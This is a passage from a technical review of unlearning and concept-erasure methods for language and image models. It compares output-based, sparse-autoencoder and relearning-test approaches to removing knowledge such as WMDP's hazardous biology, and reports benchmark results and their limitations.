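ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) gives the model a definite way to behave on the forget texts. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, put two prefixes before each text, one attributing it to an expert on the unwanted subject and the other to a novice. They then train the model toward the probabilities

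P_new(next token) ∝ P(next token) × [P(next token | novice) / P(next token | expert)]^η

If η is 1 and a word is ten times as likely after the expert prefix, its probability is divided by ten before rescaling. A retain term keeps the probabilities on other texts unchanged, and smaller models need a third term that trains them to continue text fluently.

Results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, show how the parts work together. The last column measures how improbable the edited model's text on the erased subject is according to a second model, so lower means more fluent.

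| Version of Zephyr | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 44.3% | 58.5% | 6.0 |
| RMU | 30.5% | 27.3% | 57.5% | 24.8 |
| ELM | 29.7% | 27.2% | 56.6% | 10.9 |
| ELM without the retain term | 24.3% | 25.8% | 23.6% | 22.0 |

The version without the retain term has the best forget scores because it has lost nearly everything.

Of these language-model objectives, ELM's comes closest to stating a scope, through its prefixes. "Bioweapons" names a whole subject, and the model's own predictions for experts and novices determine which words to suppress. But this selection happens only on the forget texts. Gandikota and colleagues introduce the retain term to protect "related but safe concepts", then define its data as text unrelated to the erased concept. They also report some damage to neighbouring subjects.

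### Erasing from image models

An image model of the diffusion type starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a prompt. Let ε(x, c) be the noise that the original model predicts in a half-finished image x when the prompt is c, and ε(x) its prediction with no prompt. The difference ε(x, c) − ε(x) is what the prompt contributes. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, trains a copy of the model so that its prediction for c becomes

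ε(x) − η[ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

and the prompt now steers the image away from the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss in full as the squared distance between the copy's prediction and this target.

ESD needs only the concept's name and has no retain set. *CRCE* (2025) criticises it for considering neither related nor unrelated concepts. How far the erasure spreads depends on which weights the engineer trains. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style by training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, other artists' styles hardly changed. When they trained the remaining layers instead, they also removed parts of Van Gogh's style from other artists' pictures.

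Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces training with a formula. A cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding of each word in the prompt (its vector from a text encoder) by a matrix W. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose a new W that minimises

sum over erased concepts of ‖Wcᵢ − vᵢ‖² + sum over preserved concepts of ‖Wcⱼ − W₀cⱼ‖²

where W₀ is the old matrix and vᵢ is its output for a harmless substitute, such as "art" in place of an artist's name. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, which takes less than a minute to compute. *Empty SPACE* (2026) includes a third term in the objective, which helps to preserve other concepts and makes sure that the solution exists, and develops a version that leaves W sparse.

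The solution also shows what happens to a concept on neither list. Suppose there is one erased concept, c, and let K be the sum of cⱼcⱼᵀ over the preserved concepts. If K is invertible, the output for any other embedding x changes by

(v − W₀c) × cᵀK⁻¹x / (1 + cᵀK⁻¹c)

If the preserved embeddings cover every direction equally and x is as long as c, x moves in the same direction as c, and the distance it moves is c's distance multiplied by the cosine between them. An artist whose embedding has a cosine of 0.7 with the erased artist's would move 70% as far. Gandikota and colleagues warn of this effect in an earlier method without a preserve list, where an edit that makes doctors female might also change teachers.

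UCE's preserve list can include concepts closely related to the one being erased. When Gandikota and colleagues erased artists, they preserved the remaining artists on a list of 1,000. They could erase about 100 before images of ordinary scenes deteriorated. When they erased 500, a score for how well images match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1.

CARE, from July 2026, applies the same idea to activations. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, take the target's direction t in a cross-attention layer and compute

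d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

where the rows of B are the vectors of M concepts to keep and γ is a constant. This shrinks the parts of t that the kept concepts share, and CARE then subtracts along d instead of t. When they erased Snoopy, images of Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob changed less than with AdaVD, the method that CARE modifies, and the score for Snoopy's presence also fell slightly further (19.4 compared with 20.3, from 28.5 originally). But when they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's score fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. CARE explicitly protects related concepts, and nothing in it extends the erasure to them.

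### Forgetting more than the reference model

Recent methods for language models focus on keeping the retain score high. KUDA, by Fang and colleagues, finds the layers that contribute most to recalling facts and turns their activations on forget texts away from their original directions. Before each update, it removes the parts of the gradient that would noticeably change a layer's output on the retain set. If retained inputs x satisfy xΔW = 0, then x(W + ΔW) = xW, so the update does not change the layer's output on them. An unlisted related concept gets the same protection if its inputs lie in the span of the retained inputs.

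*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) instead trains the model to be uncertain about each token of the forget set and stops once it is uncertain enough. Between these steps, it restores the model's performance on the retain set, with a penalty that grows whenever the retain loss exceeds a fixed limit.

Both papers report strong results, and both methods overshoot the reference model. On the MUSE benchmark's questions about a set of BBC news articles, KUDA's retain score was 53.1, compared with 55.0 for the original model and 39.0 for RMU. Its forget score fell from 63.4 to 0.3, but a reference model that had never seen the articles scored 33.3 because it could answer partly from other knowledge. Fang and colleagues count forgetting on this measure as complete once the score is below the reference, so they do not penalise KUDA for scoring far below it. On TOFU, BLADE's combined score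 for forgetting and retention was at least 0.80 on every task with a 1-billion-parameter model, while the reference models scored between 0.65 and 0.68.

If a method scores better than the reference model, the model it produces no longer behaves like one that never learned the material. It may refuse or garble answers to any question on the subject, or it may have lost related knowledge that came from other texts. The two scores don't show which of these happened.

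### What two averages miss

The scores miss concepts between the two lists, and because they are averages, they can also hide changes to concepts on the lists. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a 30-point loss in one subject would lower the average by only about half a point. CUT lowered Zephyr's MMLU score from 58.5% to 57.0%, but Li and colleagues found large drops in virology and computer security, the two subjects closest to the forget set.

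The choice of retain set makes such damage likely. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and computing, but they trained with general Wikipedia articles instead. These worked better with CUT because retain texts close to the forget set taught the model the unwanted material again. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues measured the overlap in vocabulary between several benchmarks' forget and retain sets. For MUSE's news articles, where both sets come from the BBC, the similarity was 0.96, compared with 0.45 or less for TOFU. Every method they tested did relatively poorly on the news articles, and they suspect the overlap is responsible, although the datasets differ in other ways too.

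Some evidence suggests the opposite failure, in which too little is removed. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and found that performance dropped much more on WMDP's own biology questions than on new questions about the nearest Wikipedia topics. They conclude that the methods suppress particular wordings more than the underlying concepts. But the Wikipedia questions probably ask about more ordinary facts, which could also explain the difference. Li and colleagues' biology forget texts were also papers that had served as sources for WMDP's questions, so unlearning them would affect those questions more, whatever their wording.

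Defenders of the protocol can reasonably reply that these faults come from short lists, which anyone can lengthen. Writing more questions is also less of an obstacle now. Starting from 584 topics in WMDP, Rinberg and colleagues used a language model to write 352,961 questions about related articles, enough to plot accuracy at increasing distance from the target. But a longer test does not give the training method a better retain set, and the evaluator still has to decide which answers should survive. For example, after an erasure of anthrax, whether a wrong answer about other *Bacillus* species counts as damage or success depends on whether those species belong on the retain list or the forget list.

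## The view that the concept's features should be found and switched off

Researchers who use SAEs prefer to determine what belongs to a concept by looking inside the model. They call an erasure complete when no feature that represents the concept can still affect the output.

The best argument for switching off features is that people can read the list of features before anyone deletes anything. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which one feature responds to viral infections in mammals and promotes words such as "virus" and "viral", while another responds to writing about organisational research. An engineer who wants to erase dangerous virology can switch off the first and keep the second, and a colleague who disagrees can name the feature they would have kept. RMU provides no such list, because it pushes the whole activation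 toward a random vector. An edit confined to the listed features should also do less damage elsewhere.

The first attempts were disappointing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that setting features to zero had little effect on WMDP's biology questions, while forcing many of them to negative values had side effects. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) attributes the side effects to imprecise edits and proposes editing only when a classifier finds the input relevant. Both papers edit activations while the model runs, but two later methods, CRISP and PISCES, change the weights.

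### Training a model to keep features silent

CRISP starts with a target corpus and a benign one. For biology, these are abstracts of expert-level virology papers and abstracts from general biology. It computes two numbers for each SAE feature:

Δ = (target tokens on which the feature is active) − (benign tokens on which it is active)

ρ = (total activation on target text) / (total activation on benign text)

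CRISP takes the features with the largest Δ and discards those whose ratio ρ is below a threshold. The ratio is needed because a very common feature, such as one for formatting, can have a large Δ even if it is only slightly more active on the target text.

Fine-tuning then uses three losses. The first reduces the selected features' activation on target text. The second keeps activations on benign text close to the original model's, and the third does the same for 20 harmless sentences about the target subject, so that the model can still write fluently about it.

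On Llama, CRISP reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on high-school and college biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU (34.5% and 67.8%) and ELM (41.4% and 62.2%) did worse on both. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, RMU reduced WMDP biology accuracy slightly more than CRISP did (to 27.8%, compared with 29.7%), but it also left accuracy on high-school and college biology lower (48.8%, compared with 54.5%). The differences on cybersecurity were smaller.

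These are good benchmark results with the usual gaps. A model would score 30.9% if it still knew about 8% of the answers and guessed the rest. The retention test also leaves out virology, the neighbouring subject that an earlier method damaged. And the combined score that Ashuach and colleagues use to rank the methods is hard to interpret, since on cybersecurity the unedited Gemma scores higher (52.6) than the CRISP version (49.0).

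The list of features is also hard to interpret from labels alone. Two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma were labelled as relating to flowers and financial crises. Closer inspection showed that the "flower" feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on texts about poisoning and terrorism. Both probably belonged on the list, but someone who had read only the labels would have removed them.

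A feature can also be silenced without removing the information it represents. In an SAE, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the activation's components exceeds a threshold. Fine-tuning can satisfy CRISP's first loss by lowering a limited number of these sums, which leaves most of a 4,096-dimensional activation free to carry the same information in another form. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may remain in distributed representations and do not guarantee complete removal.

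A feature's activity on the target text also doesn't show how much harm removing it will do. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that engineers choose features by how active they are but suppress everything in the activation that lies along those features' decoder directions. Because of superposition, this also suppresses contributions from overlapping features. On TOFU's invented authors, *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) found that removing ordinary SAE features harmed retained knowledge almost as much as the knowledge to be forgotten. TOFU is a hard test for this approach because its authors differ in little except their facts. The proposed remedy is to train the SAE on many rewordings of the same target, with the retain examples as a contrast.

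### Editing directions in the weights

PISCES makes its edit without any fine-tuning. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, work on the MLP layers of a language model, which earlier research had linked to the recall of facts. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

The v's are model weights, and only the a's depend on the input, so an SAE trained on the layer's outputs can also break each v down into features.

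Gur-Arieh and colleagues find a concept's features by checking which words each feature's decoder direction makes more or less likely as the next token. They keep the features for which many of these words relate to the concept, then check the selection by hand. Let m be the strength of one of these features in a vector v, and M its greatest strength in any vector of that layer. Wherever m is at least τM, they replace it with −μM and rebuild v from its features. The constant τ controls how many vectors they edit, and μ controls how negative the new strength is. They leave the other vectors unchanged because rebuilding a vector introduces a small error, and these errors add up.

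The PISCES experiments covered eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, baseball and uranium, in the instruction-following versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept had 50 open questions, plus further questions on similar subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. The last column of the table shows results after the edited model was fine-tuned on text about the concept, with any passages that contained answers to the test questions removed. All figures are percentages of the original model's score.

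| Model and method | Target concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Target after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES's headline figure of 7.7% is hardly better than RMU's 8.3%, since each has a margin of error of almost three points. On similar subjects, PISCES has a 30-point advantage over ELM on Gemma, but its advantage over RMU on Llama is also too small to matter. PISCES is clearly better at limiting how much accuracy returns after fine-tuning, by about 28 points over RMU on both models and 38 points over ELM on Llama. Even so, Llama recovered about two-thirds of its original accuracy.

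How well PISCES works depends on the features it can find. In Gemma, Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored how well each selected feature matched the target concept; one chosen for baseball, for example, represented sports in general. Concepts with better-matched features had lower accuracy after the edit, with a correlation of −0.72. Golf, baseball and the Republic of Ireland had clear features and were among the best results, while uranium had none and did poorly. However, the model also tended to lose more general knowledge when more features were selected for a concept, with a correlation of −0.64 between the number of features and the MMLU score. Both correlations are based on only eleven concepts, but they suggest that adding features to be on the safe side will reduce the model's general knowledge.

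### When one concept has many features

If an engineer misses one of a concept's features, part of the concept can remain untouched. Suppose ten features each cover a tenth of the facts about a subject, and the engineer finds and switches off nine of them. The model should then lose nine-tenths of the facts and keep the rest. If it guesses on the lost facts, it would score only 32.5% on a four-option test, even though one part of the subject is intact.

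SAEs often divide concepts in this way, which researchers call feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. In the ideal case that *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines, the new features together cover the inputs of the old one and hardly overlap. An engineer who knows only the comma feature would then be unlikely to find the others in texts that activate it.

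Larger dictionaries tend to split concepts into more features. The extra features may correspond to real distinctions in the model, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that splitting can also improve an SAE's training score without recovering anything new. The number of features an engineer has to find therefore depends partly on the SAE, and two teams with different dictionaries could list different features for the same model and concept.

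Absorption is a related problem that is harder to notice. A general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific feature represents the general concept there instead. For example, a feature for bacteria might activate on texts about most bacteria but not on those about anthrax, because the anthrax feature already includes the bacteria direction. Switching off the bacteria feature would then have no effect on the anthrax texts, even though the examples that activate it most strongly would all look right.

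SAE training encourages this arrangement. Let p and q be perpendicular directions of length 1 for "bacteria" and for whatever is particular to anthrax. Suppose a text about anthrax has the activation p + q. Two separate features can represent it with a strength of 1 each, and a single feature in the direction (p + q)/√2 can represent it equally well with a strength of √2. Classic SAEs are trained with a penalty proportional to the total strength, which absorption lowers from 2 to about 1.41 without reducing accuracy. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, one broad comparison of dictionaries found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, which rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary.

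One response is to use many features at once. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the decoder directions of 1,024 features to guide changes to Gemma's weights. On cybersecurity questions disguised with jailbreak prompts, the model's accuracy was 13.59% lower than with a method that steered a single cybersecurity feature, and 2.83% lower than with RMU. The single-feature method did not change the weights, though, so the number of features may not explain the 13.59% gap.

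### One feature per concept

*SAEmnesia* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent splitting by training the SAE with concept labels, which come from the prompts that produced the images. It uses the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. The method starts from an ordinary SAE and assigns each concept to the feature that is most specific to it. Further training then adds a loss of −log σ(v) for every concept present in an image, where v is the assigned feature's input before sparsification and σ squashes it to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small only when the assigned feature responds strongly. To erase a concept, the engineer multiplies its one assigned feature by a negative number.

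The benchmark averages three scores: how often a classifier fails to recognise the erased object, how often it recognises other objects, and how often it recognises styles. SAEmnesia scored 91.51%, compared with 82.29% for SAeUron, an earlier method that uses an unsupervised SAE. SAEmnesia needed 7 trial settings per concept, while SAeUron needed 210 because it searches over combinations of features as well as strengths. When Cassano and colleagues erased nine objects one after another, SAEmnesia scored 92.4% on erasure and SAeUron 64%, but SAEmnesia's accuracy on everything it was supposed to keep fell to 60.9%. SalUn, which edits weights and uses no SAE, scored higher than both on single objects, at 94.28%.

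Cassano and colleagues also checked whether each concept's information had moved into one feature. A simple classifier given only the assigned feature recognised objects almost as well as one given all the features. This shows that one feature is enough to detect the concept, but the other features may still carry information about it, which a complete erasure would have to remove.

Similar concepts remain a problem too. The training discourages overlap between objects and styles but not between one object and another. The same feature was the most active one for both cats and dogs at 10 of the 50 steps of image generation, exactly as often as in SAeUron. Some other versions of SAEmnesia had no such overlap, but they scored lower overall. The method also depends on a list of concepts, 70 in this case, and Cassano and colleagues expect difficulties with 20,000 or more. (*C²R* (2026) proposes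 a training penalty on spreading a concept over several features, which would avoid the need for labels.)

### Detecting a concept and removing it

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, June 2026), which shares three authors with SAEmnesia, presents evidence against switching features off at all. The researchers tested SAEmnesia, SAeUron and two other SAEs, one of them on a newer image model, SDXL Turbo, and compared each image patch's activations before and after the edit. With a typical edit strength, between 19% and 84% of the edited values fell outside the original distribution, depending on the SAE. The later layers therefore received activations unlike any in their training.

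Switching off features also damaged the images. A vision-language model found visible artefacts in 49.8% of SAEmnesia's images and 57% of SAeUron's, compared with 2% of the original model's. On a smaller set of images, the majority of 18 human annotators saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's images and in none of the original model's. This damage casts doubt on the earlier benchmark scores, because the benchmark counts a horse as erased when the classifier can't recognise it in a ruined image.

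The same SAEs were good at locating objects, so the researchers used the features only to mark the patches that contained the object, and replaced those patches' activations with others from the same image. For SAEmnesia, artefacts fell to 15.5% and recognition of styles rose from 88.5% to 98.0%, while the erasure score dropped only from 94.7% to 91.4%. When annotators preferred one version to the other, they chose the replacement 95.5% of the time.

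Detection was still incomplete. With SAeUron, replacing only the marked patches gave an erasure score of 49.1%, and also replacing the patches next to them raised it to 85.4%. Some information about the object was evidently present where its features were too weakly active to be detected. On SDXL Turbo, replacement made the images much cleaner, but the erasure score was only 14.4%, so the object usually remained in the image.

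*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) also uses features to detect when a language model is about to produce material it was meant to forget. Some of the remaining damage to answers it was meant to keep seemed to come from the style of the training examples, so the detector may have partly learned how the forgotten answers were phrased.

### Still able to read French

A feature may also control whether a model expresses something without storing what the model knows about it. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) showed that changing a single feature could switch the output language of Gemma models with up to 90% success. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) suppressed one French-specific feature in Gemma 3 and measured how well the model could still write, understand and translate French. The model stopped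 producing French, but its comprehension of French and its MMLU score were intact.

A defender of feature-level erasure could reply that this was the wrong feature. Choosing which language to write in is separate from knowing its words and grammar, and a researcher who wanted to erase French would have to find the features for those too. That is a fair answer, but it means that a clear label and a dramatic change in output are not enough to show that the list of features is complete. The experiment also changed activations, not weights, so it doesn't directly refute CRISP or PISCES. CRISP's multiple-choice test gives some protection against the same mistake, because a model can choose an answer without writing about the subject.

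Even a complete list of an SAE's features might not be enough, because behaviour can persist through the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes this part as invisible to any edit of features.

A natural way to find the rest of the features that the SAE does capture is to start from a known feature and look for others with similar decoder directions. This would work in the absorption example, where the anthrax feature (p + q)/√2 has a cosine of 0.71 with the bacteria feature p and would stand out among thousands of nearly perpendicular directions. But the usual training of an SAE does not require the pieces of a split concept to point in similar directions, let alone the features of two different concepts that are close in meaning. The search would find these features only if their directions happened to be similar enough.

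## The view that further training should not bring the concept back

Fine-tuning brought Llama back to about two-thirds of its original accuracy on the concepts that PISCES had erased, although the training text left out the answers. Training cannot supply a fact that its data neither state nor imply, so if such a fact comes back, the weights must have held it all along, and the unlearning only made it harder to reach. Relearning tests, which rest on this reasoning, fine-tune an unlearned model on other data and measure how much forgotten knowledge returns. Researchers who rely on these tests call an erasure complete only if none of it returns.

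The reasoning holds however the model stores the fact. A researcher using probes has to pick the right layer and kind of probe, and one using SAEs depends on the dictionary. Fine-tuning can change any weight, so it may exploit a trace that probes and SAEs would both miss. People also fine-tune models all the time, usually for harmless reasons. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), researchers used five common methods to unlearn a set of facts from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, until it got every question about them wrong. They then trained the unlearned models on 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, and most of the models recovered some of the facts.

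*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) traces this idea to classical research on memory, which used the word "savings" for the faster relearning of something a person seems to have forgotten. Savings can reveal a memory that tests of recall and recognition miss. Researchers have disagreed, though, about what relearning should be compared with to judge whether it is faster.

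### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

In earlier relearning tests, researchers fine-tuned a neural network on a little of the forgotten material and counted the steps until performance returned. Nobody could say how many steps would show that the knowledge had gone, and the fine-tuning might have taught the network that knowledge again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that avoids both problems.

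They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 instead, and someone had trained and then unlearned a model in that world. If the unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two worlds. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing gives no help in predicting the other. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it from accuracy. They split the facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. Then they fine-tune the model on T and ask it about V.

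The facts used for retraining (T) have to come from the unlearned facts, so that the unlearning method has treated them in the same way as the facts used for testing (V). If the method trained the model to withhold such answers in general, retraining on T should undo this for V as well. T also has to be independent of V. If T included the fact that an organisation celebrated its fiftieth anniversary in 1998 and V included its founding year, the model could work out the year from T, and a rise in accuracy would not be evidence about what the weights had held.

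One of their datasets therefore pairs twentieth-century events with the years in which they happened, since knowing the date of one event helps little in working out the date of another. A second groups MMLU's subjects into broad categories with little in common, and a third is a version of WMDP without the questions that overlap. In each dataset, T had 628 questions and V had 157. The unlearning used plain statements of the facts, while the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not pass by suppressing one format.

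Deeb and Roger applied gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, at strengths that cost it no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material. They score the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

Retraining the original model as well corrects for any effect the training has on a model's skill at multiple-choice questions. The recovery rate for knowledge from the model's original training was at least 88% for every method tested.

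The figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 68%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 60%, which corresponds to about 81% of the original knowledge after correcting for guessing. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. On the historical dates, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

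They also checked that the test can detect knowledge they knew the model still had. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half, so the first half must have kept the information. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those birthdays from 98% to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

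Invented birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment, where unlearning could change the whole model. RMU again hid most of them, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods may have removed them. Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge added by fine-tuning is shallower and easier to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports this for models that handle both images and text, which forgot fine-tuned knowledge faster than knowledge from their original training. TOFU's invented authors all reach the model through fine-tuning, so a method that passes a relearning test on TOFU could easily fail one on real knowledge.

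Failing to recover V does not prove that it is gone. A method that hid each fact in a separate part of the model could pass the test, since uncovering one fact would not help uncover the others. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, which may not exist for a general ability like programming.

### What later methods have changed

Several recent methods hold up better under relearning, although most of the evidence comes from tests that are harder to interpret. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested relearning of WMDP's biology material with samples from the forget set. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% after unlearning with NPO, and relearning on 60 samples raised this to 63%. With a training term meant to make the model resist such fine-tuning, it reached only 36%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) used a tenth of the forget set for relearning.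 Models recovered less text when the unlearning method updated each weight matrix as a whole than when the same method used ordinary updates, and one of the whole-matrix methods stayed close to a reference model throughout.

When the relearning data come from the forget set, a rising score is ambiguous, because the training may be teaching the answers afresh. A score that stays low is also ambiguous, because the model may still have the knowledge but have become hard to train. Deeb and Roger tested an earlier method of this sort, which adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. After they tried many training settings, the treated model recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

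A reference model that was never trained on the concept helps to show whether further training recovers the concept or teaches it anew. *SHRED* (2026) fine-tunes unlearned models on 40 examples about TOFU's forgotten authors and compares the resulting gain with the gain from the same examples in a model never trained on those authors. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) makes the same comparison for models of knowledge graphs, using relearning data that contain none of the forgotten facts. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers trained from scratch without one class recognised that class with 58% to 100% accuracy on one dataset after a recovery procedure. Without this control, such accuracy in an unlearned model would be wrongly counted as evidence that it had retained the class.

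Other work follows Deeb and Roger's design more closely. *RepSelect* (2026) relearns from harmful examples that do not overlap with the ones used for testing. On a task about the tendency to produce text on animal abuse, the competing methods matched RepSelect before relearning, but relearning completely reversed their effect. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that forgotten knowledge did not return after further training on its retain set. Doing well on listed questions does not guarantee that a method will withstand further training. BLADE outscored even the reference models on TOFU but did badly when Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned it on the forget set.

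### Does the subject or the sentence bring it back?

If harmless training can restore forgotten knowledge, a tester has to know which harmless training to try. The obvious guess is text on a related subject, and Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, found support for it. They made models forget Harry Potter, WMDP's hazardous material, or facts about 200 famous people, and then fine-tuned them on text at three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter, the closest text described the character, the next was about wizards and magic in general, and the last was *Lorem ipsum*, the mock Latin that printers use as filler. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new one. These are the results after gradient ascent:

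| Forgotten subject | Before relearning | Closest text | Looser text | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Recovery generally follows relevance across the rows, and Hu and colleagues conclude that relevance seems to matter. But after the famous people were unlearned with NPO, text about car brands restored slightly more than text about films and celebrities. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why related text could restore deleted knowledge. Training on such text may raise the probability of replies that contain the knowledge more than that of replies that don't, even if the text includes none of the deleted examples.

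Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. Hu and colleagues had trained on each text for one full pass, but the texts differed in length, so the model took more training steps on some than on others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiments with the same number of steps for every text and took the highest score reached during training. Most of the advantage of the closest text disappeared. The looser text often led to nearly as much recovery, and for Harry Potter even the filler did.

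The closest text for Harry Potter also contains a test answer. Hu and colleagues wanted relearning texts without any answers, but this one gives Harry's date of birth, which one of the test questions asks for. Some of the original advantage may therefore have come from the model learning that answer from the text.

Yoon and colleagues think that what matters is the form of the sentences. They measure it with

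similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits that turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

This explanation is weak for Hu and colleagues' texts. All nine similarities to the forgotten material are between 0.18 and 0.23, and for WMDP and the famous people, ranking the texts by similarity gives the same order as ranking them by relevance, so the similarities cannot distinguish between the two accounts.

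The TOFU experiment is a much better test because it compares form and subject directly. Yoon and colleagues made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model forget ten invented authors. The target questions asked for an author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth. The same-subject relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, while the same-form set asked for the full names of authors the model was meant to remember. The average similarity to the target was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-subject set.

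Training on the same-form set restored more names than training on the same-subject set after all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO, and SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from the original's outputs on the forget set. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form set restored names within a few updates, while the same-subject set restored none however long training continued. SCRUB had suppressed the names soonest, and the same-form set brought them all back. In one set of runs, the model gave 20% of the names after 11 steps of same-form training and 80% after 23, but none at any point during same-subject training. There were only about ten names, so each one changes the percentage considerably, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

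The same-subject set failed even though it contained the missing names. One of its questions is where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the answer is Kuwait City. Training on that did not lead the model to answer the reverse question. Yoon and colleagues also tried both sets on a reference model that had never been trained on the ten authors, and it produced none of the names, so the recovered names came from the unlearned model's weights.

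Yoon and colleagues argue that the forgotten names came back because gradient ascent had mostly suppressed the wrong words. TOFU's answers about names nearly all begin the same way ("The full name of the author is..."), and unlearning made these stock words improbable much faster than the names that followed. When Yoon and colleagues supplied the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Training on other authors' names makes the opening probable again, and the model then continues it with the forgotten name.

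### Paraphrasing the forget set

If that is right, engineers can prevent the problem by varying the form of the questions in the forget set. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each target question in a different form, discarded rewrites that changed the meaning or were too similar to each other, and used the rest for unlearning in place of the originals. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-form set no longer restored any names.

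This test is limited because paraphrasing also lowered the similarity between the relearning set and the questions used for unlearning, from 0.45 to 0.22, so the relearning set was no longer well matched to what the model had unlearned. But the researchers got separate evidence by supplying the stock opening to the new model, which gave 30% of the names after 25 unlearning steps and none later on.

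Paraphrasing also reduced the side effects, probably because the model needed fewer steps to forget. A combined score rose from 0.40 to 0.49 for real authors and from 0.16 to 0.31 for the authors the model was supposed to remember. But 0.31 is still poor, and the model's answers about the second group overlapped with the correct ones by only 41%. Paraphrases from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model worked almost as well as GPT-4o's.

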